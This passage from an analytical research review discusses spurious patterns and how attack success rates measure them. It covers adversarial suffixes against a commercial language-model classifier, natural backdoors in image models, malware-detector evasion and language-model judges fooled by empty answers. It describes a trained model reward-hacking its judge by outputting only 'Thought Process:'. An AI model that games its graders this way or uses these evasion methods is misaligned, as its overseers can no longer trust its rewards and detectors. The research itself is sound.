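The 2019 models were each trained on one dataset for one task. Many classifiers are now general language models that receive the task as an instruction, perhaps with a few examples. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) found that short strings added to the end of an input can lower these classifiers' accuracy across several tasks and models.

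In October 2026, Liu, Wang and Xiao (*FlipJev*) tested Jev, a commercial system made by TypeSafe. Jev receives a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. For each of nine public datasets, they asked it one yes-or-no question about the texts, such as whether a news text is about sports. They attacked only texts for which "yes" was correct and Jev gave it a probability of at least 80%. Their search, which had no access to gradients, made random word-level edits to a short suffix, kept the versions that most raised the probability of "no" on ten texts, and repeated the process.

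They barred words that name the subject of the question, so that the suffix couldn't change the right answer. They left a tenth dataset, of film reviews, out of the totals because added text can alter a review's sentiment. On texts not used in the search, the suffixes changed 114 of 264 answers (43%), with rates from 10% to 67% across datasets. With no suffix or with a neutral note, none of the 264 answers changed. The text the search started from also changed no answers on these datasets, and it was a closer control because it resembled many of the final suffixes.

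The suffixes seem to exploit the way Jev responds to wording about the answer itself. Most mentioned the negative answer, but plain commands to give the wrong answer had no effect. When Liu, Wang and Xiao altered the suffixes to see which parts mattered, no variant changed more than 4% of the answers overall. As with the SQuAD triggers, a ranking of single words would probably miss this pattern.

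They also tested each suffix on the other datasets, which had different texts and a different question. They call this transfer, although the model stays the same. The average success rate over 72 combinations was 18%. One suffix, found on full-length scientific papers with a question about computer science, changed between 90% and 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including news texts and patents. A correlation between particular words and one topic can't explain this result. On new papers from its own dataset, the same suffix changed only 50% of the answers. Those papers averaged about 2,800 tokens, while the texts in the five other datasets averaged fewer than 300, so a suffix may have less effect in a long text.

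Under the definition of reliance used here, Jev relies on wording that has nothing to do with the question. We don't know whether that wording predicted "no" in Jev's training data. Outsiders can query Jev but can't inspect its weights, and without the training data they can't run the PMI check that made the SNLI results informative.

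## Patterns that occur naturally in image datasets

Patterns are harder to search for in photographs than in text. A researcher can search a text dataset for the word "nobody" and count the labels of the examples that contain it, but the same object has different pixel values in every photograph. Much of the research on natural patterns uses ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which is too large to check by eye. Researchers have added patterns to images of other classes, shown classifiers patterns without the objects they usually accompany, and compared accuracy on ordinary photographs with and without the patterns. Only the first method gives an attack success rate in the strict sense.

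### What the three designs measure

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2023) found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of a feeder in another 15%. To test whether a classifier relies on feeders, one could paste a feeder into photographs of cars or dogs and measure what fraction the classifier then labels "hummingbird". This fraction is a targeted attack success rate. The rest of each picture stays the same, including the evidence for the true label if the feeder doesn't cover it. However, a car with a feeder pasted onto it may look unlike anything in the training data.

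Real photographs of feeders with no hummingbird avoid that problem. The share that the classifier labels "hummingbird" resembles an attack success rate, but these photographs have no clean versions for comparison. Many of them also contain none of the 1,000 classes, so every label is wrong, and the useful information is which one the classifier chooses.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy on photographs of hummingbirds with and without a feeder gives a difference in accuracy and involves no attack. The two sets of photographs may differ in more than the feeder.

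These tests can disagree about the same classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up points and labels an image "hummingbird" when the total exceeds 3, and suppose other objects don't affect the total.

| | Points for the bird | Points for the feeder | Answer for a feeder alone | Answer for a bird alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5 | 4 | Hummingbird | Hummingbird |
| Classifier B | 2 | 2 | Something else | Something else |

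Classifiers A and B both recognise a hummingbird at a feeder, and both rely on the feeder. Pasting a feeder into other pictures always makes A label them "hummingbird", but never has this effect on B. Removing the feeder from photographs of hummingbirds doesn't change A's accuracy, but it lowers B's from 100% to 0%. An attack success rate measures whether the pattern is enough to produce the label, while the gap in accuracy between images with and without the pattern is closer to measuring whether the pattern is necessary.

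### Triggers found on normally trained models

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural backdoors in 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers that they had downloaded from public sources. They modelled their searches on 20 kinds of trigger that earlier researchers had planted. For a patch, the search adjusts a mask $m$, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern $\delta$, which supplies the new values:

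$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

It looks for the mask and pattern that make the target class $t$ most probable while keeping the change small:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log p_t(x_i')+\lambda\,R(x_i,x_i')\Big]$$

The penalty $R$, weighted by $\lambda$, rises steeply as the change approaches a size limit. For most kinds of trigger, Tao and colleagues searched using 100 images per CIFAR10 model and 300 per ImageNet model, then scored the trigger on the whole test set. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than planted triggers of the same kind.

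They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in each of the 54 models. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a standard VGG16 network assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to the target class. The table gives success rates for some of the trigger types on 20 CIFAR10 models.

| Trigger | What it does to the image | Average rate | Range over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small region | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
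| Composite | Replaces half the image with part of another | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.5% | 73.5–99.6% |
| Reflection | Overlays another picture, as if reflected in glass | 79.7% | 60.5–91.9% |
| Filter | Changes the colour and style | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| WaNet | Bends lines slightly | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

Tao and colleagues divide by the whole test set, and some models still reach exactly 100%, so the successes must include images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR10 test set. If the models still assign all of those images to the target class, the average rate over the other nine classes is 87.0% for patches and 23.9% for WaNet. The correction hardly matters for the strong triggers, but it removes about a quarter of WaNet's rate. The published rates are also maxima, apparently over the five or six target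 classes tried for each model, so they describe each model's most vulnerable target class rather than a typical one.

The highest rate in the table, for composite images, is the weakest evidence of a spurious pattern, because a composite is half one thing and half another and it isn't clear that the original label is still the only correct one. Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising. Their definition of a backdoor requires that a person would still classify the changed image as before, but instead of asking people, they limit the size of the change. That is a reasonable substitute when the change is a patch covering 1% of the picture.

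The search can also succeed with patterns that nobody had in mind beforehand. Tao and colleagues tried a new kind of trigger that changes an image's frequencies (the fine and coarse wave patterns that add up to the picture). The triggers looked like raindrops or ripples on water and reached an average attack success rate of 89.4% on the 20 CIFAR10 models. A search with this much freedom may find a trigger for almost any model. Its success shows that the model is vulnerable, but not whether the trigger corresponds to anything in the training data.

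The conference paper is a revised version of the preprint *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), so the two are one piece of evidence. Both report 315 backdoors and the same VGG16 patch. The preprint's abstract counts 56 models, but its description of the study lists 40 for images and 14 for text, which matches the conference paper's figure of 54. The conference paper calls the backdoors "inherent" instead of "natural". The preprint states that retraining can remove the vulnerabilities it studied, while the conference paper states only that retraining might do so to some extent.

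*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* uses "natural backdoor" in a different sense. It searches datasets such as ImageNet for objects that often appear together. An attacker could turn these objects into triggers by relabelling some of the photographs, but a model trained on the original labels does not necessarily respond to them as triggers.

### The case for the dataset as the cause

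Tao and colleagues conclude that dataset composition is the main cause of natural backdoors, chiefly because triggers found on some models also work on others. They searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR10 models of different designs, then tried them on five other models. Most success rates on these five were above 70%. The weakest trigger, a universal change of style, still succeeded on about half of the test images for three of the five, whereas random guessing would give 10%.

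The result shows that models trained on CIFAR10 share some weaknesses, but not that the typical natural backdoor comes from the data. Searching on three different models at once favours triggers that transfer, because a trigger that exploits a peculiarity of one model fails on the other two. When Tao and colleagues searched on two models from the same family, the triggers usually worked much better within that family than outside it. For example, triggers built on two ResNets had low success rates on two of the smaller VGG networks. All these models had the same training data, so the differences must come from their architecture or how they were trained.

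In a second experiment, they trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training data. Triggers succeeded on 92% to 95% of images for the model they were built on and on 81% to 96% for the other two. But any two of the models had about 80% of their training images in common. The triggers were all mainly blue, which one could at least look for in the training images of the target class.

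Changing the training settings had a moderate effect on success rates. Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch with different batch sizes, optimisers and other settings. On the retrained models, they tested the triggers from their first experiment, which they had built on the original ResNet-18 and two other networks. Smaller batches lowered the success rates by around 20 points, but the rates stayed at around 50% or above, so the triggers evidently didn't depend on one particular set of weights.

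A Vision Transformer is a network that divides an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a Vision Transformer, although both had trained on CIFAR10. A trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time on that network and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet. The ResNet trigger consisted of random-looking pixels, while the transformer trigger showed features of the target class.

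This complicates the case for spurious patterns in the data. The meaningless trigger mostly failed to transfer, which suggests that it exploited something about the ResNet. The trigger that transferred contained some real evidence for the target class, so it was partly correct for a model to respond to it. Tao and colleagues suspect that models learn similar low-level spurious features from the dataset, and some of the patch triggers may well exploit such features. One could test this directly by training the same network on different photographs of the same classes and checking whether the old triggers still work. One could also measure whether the trigger's colours and textures are more common in training images of the target class, as Wallace and colleagues did for words.

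### A tennis ball as a trigger

Even a perfect link between a trigger and the training data would not show whether the pattern is spurious. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger planted by an attacker is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

They first show that a planted trigger can look ordinary. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. The edited photographs were at least somewhat realistic and kept their correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat".

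A photographer who dresses cats in hats for fun could contribute the same pictures to a dataset as an attacker. The two resulting datasets would be identical, so any method that examines only the dataset must give the same result for both. It will either flag the photographer's pictures as an attack or miss the real attack. More computing power or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in how the pictures came about.

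An attacker may not need to change the dataset. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a model trained normally on ImageNet predict the class "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this satisfies most definitions of a backdoor attack. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR10 in which adding antlers to images of other classes made models more likely to predict "deer".

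Every defence against planted triggers relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify several. Some defences assume that doctored images form a separate group in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a natural pattern such as a hat. Still others assume that training on doctored images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Another assumes that a model can do well using only features that occur in many training images, although rare features often matter for accuracy.

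Their own assumption is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average performance on images with feature $\phi$ when the training subset contains exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

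A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because a few more pictures of it help the model a great deal, while grass is a weak feature. To illustrate this definition of feature strength, researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR10's training images, changed their labels to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

A method based on this assumption would flag a natural feature if it was stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger. That may be good enough for a defender, but a researcher looking for spurious patterns can't treat a natural feature like a planted one, because the strongest feature of a class might be what defines the class.

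A photograph of a dog with a tennis ball pasted onto it does contain a tennis ball, so "tennis ball" isn't an unreasonable answer. If this attack and an attack with a hat both succeeded 90% of the time, the two rates would be equally good evidence that the added object changes the model's prediction. But to call the hat a spurious pattern and the ball a legitimate one, we need to know that cats don't normally wear hats and that the class "tennis ball" refers to tennis balls. That judgement depends on what the labels mean, which success rates don't measure.

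Whether a pattern is spurious depends on the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of flowers, which are real evidence for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features the paper identified in ImageNet, 63.8% were genuine features of some other class. An attack success rate for "flower" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class the attack targeted.

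The argument concerns only what can be inferred from the data alone, and people often know more than that. Someone with an older copy of the dataset could spot the pasted hats by comparing the files. Most people would also be suspicious of a red square in the corner of 500 unrelated photographs that all have the same label. But that suspicion rests on an assumption about what ordinary photographs look like, which is the point Khaddaj and colleagues are making.

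### Showing the feature without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues used human judgement in their search. They call a feature correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but doesn't imply that the object is there. The feature is spurious if the classifier learns to associate it with the class, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder can make the classifier predict "hummingbird" for pictures with no bird in them. It can also override the evidence for another class, as when the classifier labels bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

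Their search begins with the last layer of a classifier, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers extracted from the image. For each class $k$, they took these weighted numbers for all the training images of the class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. The class score then splits into one contribution per direction, plus a constant:

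$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+c_k$$

For hummingbirds, one of these contributions was large for photographs with a feeder.

To see what each direction responded to, the researchers started from a grey image and changed its pixels, within a fixed limit, to increase that direction's contribution. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, but the classifier still labelled it a hummingbird with high confidence, they had probably found a harmful feature. This works only with a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network would yield meaningless noise. They generated images for the 128 directions with the most variation and kept the ten whose images gave the highest confidence in the class.

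A person then looked at the ten generated images for each class, the five training photographs in which each contribution was largest, and heat maps of the relevant regions. They marked a direction as spurious only if all this evidence pointed mainly to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked the candidates and removed those they disagreed with, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

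Moayeri and colleagues, who used a related method on the same dataset, count 630 spurious features in 357 classes. They had people label the five most important features of every class as genuine or spurious, and did not require that a feature trigger the class on its own. The number of spurious features in ImageNet depends heavily on the definition used.

To test their features, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the web for photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers all labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and jets of water "fireboat". The searches used a single network, but the features also affected a wide range of other classifiers. These photographs are much clearer evidence than earlier studies, which added noise to supposedly spurious regions and found no significant difference in performance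 from adding it to the object.

The published examples are all pictures on which all four classifiers made the same mistake, so they show that a feeder can be enough to cause this mistake, but not how often it does. The probability of "hummingbird" ranges from 78% to 94% across the ten feeder pictures, and the probability of "koala" ranges from 36% to 74% across the ten eucalyptus pictures. With the minimum confidence of 85% mentioned earlier for security-critical systems, seven of the feeder pictures would still be classified as hummingbirds, and none of the eucalyptus pictures would be classified as koalas.

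Neuhaus and colleagues turned such photographs into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, with a measure of how much any ImageNet classifier depends on the features. If one counted the share of these pictures that a classifier assigns to the class, the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes would be far too low a baseline. Feeders tend to hang in gardens, and a blurred green background alone might raise the probability of "hummingbird". Photographs of similar gardens without a feeder would be a better control.

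### Comparing ordinary photographs

Moayeri and colleagues avoid both artificial images and new photographs by sorting the images that a dataset already contains. They score each image for its "spuriosity", the degree to which it shows the spurious features of its class. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of an internal feature detector $i$ to image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response over class $c$, then

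$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of detectors that people had labelled as spurious for the class. Photographs of otters in water score high, and photographs of otters on land score low.

They defined the spurious gap for each class as accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring ones. All 89 models did worse on the low-scoring images, typically by 10 to 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, and the average correlation between two models' class gaps was 0.69. They conclude that the training data matters far more than the training method.

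This is some of the best evidence that the data is responsible, because it covers many models and uses ordinary photographs. Still, the 0.69 may be too high. Every model was tested on the same twenty photographs of otters. If the ten pictures on land were blurry, or showed the animal from behind, every model would do worse on them, and the gaps would agree even if no model relied on water. With only ten pictures on each side, such chance differences are common. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on one kind of picture and 60% on the other, the standard error of the measured gap for a single class is 20 points. One could remove this effect by calculating one model's gaps on half of the pictures and the other model's on the remaining half.

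Photographs of otters on land may differ from photographs of otters in water in more than the background. Otters are seen less often on land, and their posture there may be less common in the training data. A classifier's lower accuracy on the land photographs could then be due to the posture rather than the missing water. Comparing accuracy on the two sets doesn't hold the evidence for the true label, the otter itself, fixed, so it is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on water than pasting water around the same otter would be.

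In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that models did better without the spurious feature. The largest negative gap was for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images that showed the most of a car's body. A car's body often appears with a wheel, but it is better evidence for one of ImageNet's several classes of car. Some of these photographs show a whole car and arguably have the wrong label. In an average over all classes, negative gaps would cancel out some of the positive ones, so a model with a small average gap could still rely heavily on spurious features in particular classes.

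The most robust models were CLIP-type models, which had trained on more data than ImageNet. Their accuracy on images without the spurious features was higher than their accuracy on images with those features would predict. This fits the explanation that their training data made them more robust, although their training objective, which Mateos Salles credited for their resistance to planted patterns, may also contribute.

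### Building a pattern from dataset statistics

The experiments so far used a trained network to find patterns, and the network may have added quirks of its own. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) instead searched ImageNet itself for patterns strongly linked to certain labels, filtered out links that could be due to chance, and then tested whether the remaining patterns changed the predictions of trained models. The reverse test on SNLI was similar, in that Wallace and colleagues picked words by their PMI before trying them on a model.

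A search through statistics turns up some candidates by chance, as a search for trigger words does. With 1,000 candidate patterns and 1,000 classes, a million links are possible. If a test lets through one unrelated pair in a thousand, about 1,000 of the links it finds will be due to chance. A common remedy is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the search, since any link found in the shuffled data must be a coincidence. Mandal and colleagues report using statistical controls to remove random correlations from their candidates.

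Such controls make the finding more likely to hold for other photographs of the same classes, but they don't separate patterns that models use from patterns they ignore. A network also trains on patterns that occur in its dataset by chance. Yang and colleagues found measurable effects from as few as three altered images, so a pattern that a test can't distinguish from chance may still influence a model trained on that dataset.

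Mandal and colleagues report that their patterns changed predictions in a predictable direction and were more targeted than generic corruptions, which serve here as a control pattern. Blurring an image or adding noise also causes errors, but these usually spread over many classes, whereas a pattern linked to one label should produce that label in particular. The corruption should change the image about as much as the pattern does, or the comparison will partly measure how much each one damages the image.

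The patterns also worked on models with different architectures. This matters more than it did in the experiments by Tao and colleagues, because a pattern built from dataset statistics isn't tailored to any model and so is less likely to work better on one architecture. Mandal and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the structure of the dataset causes some vulnerabilities, and they suggest that dataset auditors look for patterns an attacker could exploit.

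Their finding adds more to the evidence from attack success rates if the patterns change the predicted labels. A pattern that only moves a class from 40th place to fourth in a model's ranking wouldn't raise the rate. The choice of patterns also matters. A statistical search for whatever distinguishes photographs of oranges will probably find the colour orange, which is real evidence for the class, as "lifeless" was for the sentiment classifier.

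## Malware detectors and language-model judges

Researchers had trained or downloaded most of the classifiers discussed so far, so they could compute gradients and often inspect the training data. Someone testing a classifier in use may see only its outputs. The altered input may also need to keep functioning. If a change stops a malicious program from running, the program is no longer malicious, and a detector that labels it benign is correct.

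### Unused space in program files

Some malware detectors are neural networks that read a program file byte by byte. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, estimated how much two of them, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on parts of a Windows program that shouldn't matter. They count three parts as spurious:

- the DOS header, which Windows programs keep only for compatibility with older systems
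- slack, the unused bytes between sections that a compiler leaves for alignment
- the overlay, which is anything after the last section of the file

The researchers expected the section with the compiled code to matter most, since it determines what the program does. This expectation rests on knowledge of the file format, much as the judgement about hats and tennis balls rested on what the labels mean. It may not always hold. The researchers mention that malware developers can use the unused areas of a file, and a detector that reacted to something hidden there would be using real evidence.

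To quantify the influence of each part, they used integrated gradients, a method that compares a file with an empty baseline. The method moves from the baseline $b$ to the file $x$ in small steps (50 in this study) and averages the gradient of the network's output $f$ along the way. Treating each byte as one number for simplicity, the attribution of byte $i$ is

$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

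The share of a region $R$ is then

$$\text{share}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Perasso and colleagues averaged these shares over 210 malicious programs from seven families and 210 benign ones from a fresh installation of Windows 11. The table gives the results in per cent, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the measured regions.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Overlay | Code | Elsewhere |
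|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 4.9 | 25.7 | 0 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 7.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 51.1 | 32.7 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 2.3 | 40.8 | 0 | 48.0 | 8.9 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 2.7 | 11.2 | 0 | 55.3 | 30.8 |

They summarise each network by subtracting the spurious shares from the code's share, which gives 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN. Both scores are positive, so the code has more influence than the three spurious parts together. But each score averages over malicious and benign files, and for BBDNN the code leads by about 41 percentage points on malicious files and only 5 on benign ones.

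The slack in benign files is therefore the leading candidate for a spurious pattern, though the evidence has gaps. All the benign files came from one Windows folder, so the high share may be typical of Microsoft's system files and not of harmless programs in general. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that larger regions contribute more to the total, and without the average size of the slack we can't tell whether 41% is out of proportion to its size. Squaring the attributions also favours a few strong bytes over many weak ones. One byte with an attribution of 3 counts nine times as much as a hundred bytes with 0.1 each, although the hundred have a larger combined influence.

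### From attribution to attack

Perasso and colleagues did not attack the detectors or change any files, so their shares are not attack success rates. A share of 41% doesn't measure how many predictions would change if the slack were different.

Changing a region with a small share of the attribution was apparently enough to change most of MalConv's predictions in an earlier attack. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), which shares two authors with the newer study, also used integrated gradients, then changed a few tens of bytes in the file header. According to *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021), this lowered MalConv's confidence that the file was malicious to below 50% for 52 of 60 samples, or 87%. In the 2025 measurements, the DOS header had only 7% of the attribution on malicious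 files. The two sets of results come from different files and possibly different copies of MalConv.

The overlay is a more extreme case, with an attribution of zero. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) nevertheless presented a successful attack on MalConv, and *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports that this attack altered only the overlay and reached an evasion rate of 60%. Attribution covers only the bytes that a network reads in an existing file. MalConv reads the first megabyte, which 100 of the 420 files exceeded, and BBDNN reads the first 100 kilobytes, which 283 exceeded. An overlay beyond the limit has no influence, and a file without an overlay has no overlay bytes to measure, although an attack can add them.

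These attacks used the network's gradients to help choose their bytes, so they may have found values that never predicted anything in the training data. One could test the suspected pattern itself by giving benign programs the kind of slack found in ordinary malicious ones and counting how many the detector then flags, with random bytes in the same places as a control.

Malware has an advantage over text in such tests because a changed program that behaves exactly as before keeps its true label, whereas an added word can alter a review's meaning. However, somebody has to run the program to confirm that its behavior is unchanged. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* describes an attack with a 99% evasion rate whose developers argued that the files still worked but gave no further justification.

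### Tracing a success to a particular change

An evasion rate of 87% doesn't show which of the altered bytes mattered. Amich and Eshete argue that one has to examine the features of each successful input individually, which is how they found the weak links between alterations and wrong labels described earlier. An explanation method such as LIME estimates whether each altered feature pushes the prediction towards "benign", towards "malware" or in neither direction. LIME needs only to query the model. It randomly switches off features of the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.

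If an attack alters $P$ features, of which $b$ push towards "benign" and $m$ towards "malware", then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{b}{P},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{m}{P}$$

Suppose an attack alters 20 features, of which 8 push towards "benign", 7 towards "malware" and 5 neither way. The precision is 8/20, or 40%, and the error is 7/20, or 35%. Amich and Eshete consider a successful input strongly linked to its alterations if the precision exceeds 50%, so this input would not qualify.

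Five of the tested classifiers use a program's behaviour, recorded while it runs in an isolated environment, and two use the structure of the file. Between 33% and 67% of the adversarial inputs were strongly linked for the behaviour-based classifiers, compared with 95% and 97% for the structure-based ones. The overall average of 55%, which includes one image classifier, describes neither group well.

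They then used explanations to guide the attack, altering only features that had counted towards the true label. The table gives accuracy after the attack and the average error, in per cent, for five of the seven malware classifiers.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Error, ordinary | Accuracy, guided attack | Error, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Behaviour | 6.1 | 33.0 | 0 | 14.2 |
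| Logistic regression | Behaviour | 21.8 | 38.9 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | Behaviour | 18.6 | 60.7 | 0 | 51.3 |
| Boosted trees | File structure | 56.1 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| Deep neural network | File structure | 12.1 | 4.9 | 11.7 | 2.7 |

Accuracy fell further for every classifier, so they were more vulnerable than the ordinary attack had shown. The boosted trees had looked fairly robust at 56% partly because the alterations were poorly chosen.

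The random forest results show a weakness of the method. The guided attack altered only features that supposedly counted towards "malware" and succeeded every time, yet LIME still classified half of the alterations as counterproductive. Amich and Eshete attribute the remaining errors to the limited accuracy and stability of explanation methods, and note that LIME's linear model may be a poor fit for random forests.

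The two measures also count features without weighting them by their effect on the label. In the example with 20 alterations, the input would count as weakly linked to its alterations even if one of the eight helpful features accounted for the whole change of label.

A more direct way to look for a spurious pattern is to undo one alteration at a time and query the classifier again. With 20 alterations, that takes 20 extra queries per input. If undoing the same alteration restores the correct label in most successful attacks, that alteration is a good candidate for a pattern the classifier relies on. This method can miss a pattern when either of two alterations is enough to fool the classifier, because undoing only one leaves the label wrong.

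Amich and Eshete altered lists of program features, such as which libraries a program loads, but did not build working programs from them. Their attack success rates show how the classifiers respond to the altered lists, but not whether malware with those features could exist.

### Answers that contain no answer

Language models also act as classifiers when they grade other models' answers. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classifies the candidate as matching the reference or not. Developers use these verdicts as rewards in training, so the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

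Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Afterwards, 94% of the trained model's responses to new questions consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of its responses correct.

They then tested 12 judges with ten fixed answers. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge graded all ten answers for each of more than 18,000 questions from five datasets, three of them mathematical.

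None of these answers can be correct, so every acceptance is an error and the attack success rate is the judge's false-positive rate on them. The prompt for the general-purpose judges instructed them to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. The table gives the rates as percentages.

| Judge | Average over all answers and datasets | Range of dataset averages | Highest for one answer on one dataset |
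|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 66.2–89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 55.0–85.6 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 51.4–87.6 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 3.6–21.5 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 3.7–23.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 3.9–22.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 0.7–28.2 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 4.6–14.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 0.4–17.6 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 0.0–5.2 | 11.5 |
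| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 0.0–3.6 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 0.0–0.7 | 2.9 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and the last three are models that researchers trained specifically for grading. Zhao and colleagues built the two Master-RMs as their remedy.

An attack's success rate should be compared with the same judge's error rate on ordinary wrong answers, which can be high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a language-model judge that produced 33.6% false positives on ordinary responses to mathematics problems. For such a judge, a 35% success rate with blank answers would be little evidence of reliance on spurious patterns.

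Zhao and colleagues provide enough information to estimate a rough baseline. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If half of those answers were correct, the judge disagreed with the graders on 6% of the 500, so it accepted at most 12% of the wrong ones. It accepted empty answers far more often, at a rate of 67%. The same calculation gives GPT-4o a ceiling of 10%. Its average rate on empty answers was 14.6%, which isn't much higher, though its rates for some particular answers were.

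### Which answers work on which judges

General-Verifier's average of 9.7% comes almost entirely from two of the ten answers. It accepted a blank space and "Thought process:" about 45% of the time each, and the other eight less than 1% of the time on average. The ten answers can therefore serve as controls for one another, and comparing them shows that General-Verifier reacts to particular inputs. Llama 3 70B accepted nearly everything, so it hardly mattered which empty answer it received.

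GPT-4o also accepted some answers far more often than others. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time, the Spanish equivalent 1.9% and a comma 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues found further answers by searching for similar phrases. On the same problems, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6%. Such large differences between answers with the same meaning are good evidence that GPT-4o relied on the wording.

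Zhao and colleagues suspect a different cause for the largest judges. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution, ignoring the candidate answer. If other large judges do this too, removing the question should lower the rate. For Qwen2.5-72B, removing it lowered the average rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of harder school problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the two general datasets, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

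Under this explanation, the judge fails to check the candidate answer, rather than relying on a colon as a sign of correctness. It may fail because nothing in an empty answer contradicts the reference. A wrong number does contradict it, which would explain why the same judge usually rejects ordinary wrong answers.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A low rate can also be misleading. Among seven Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the smallest had the lowest rate, but its agreement with human graders was only 0.10, close to chance.

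### Training the judge on first sentences

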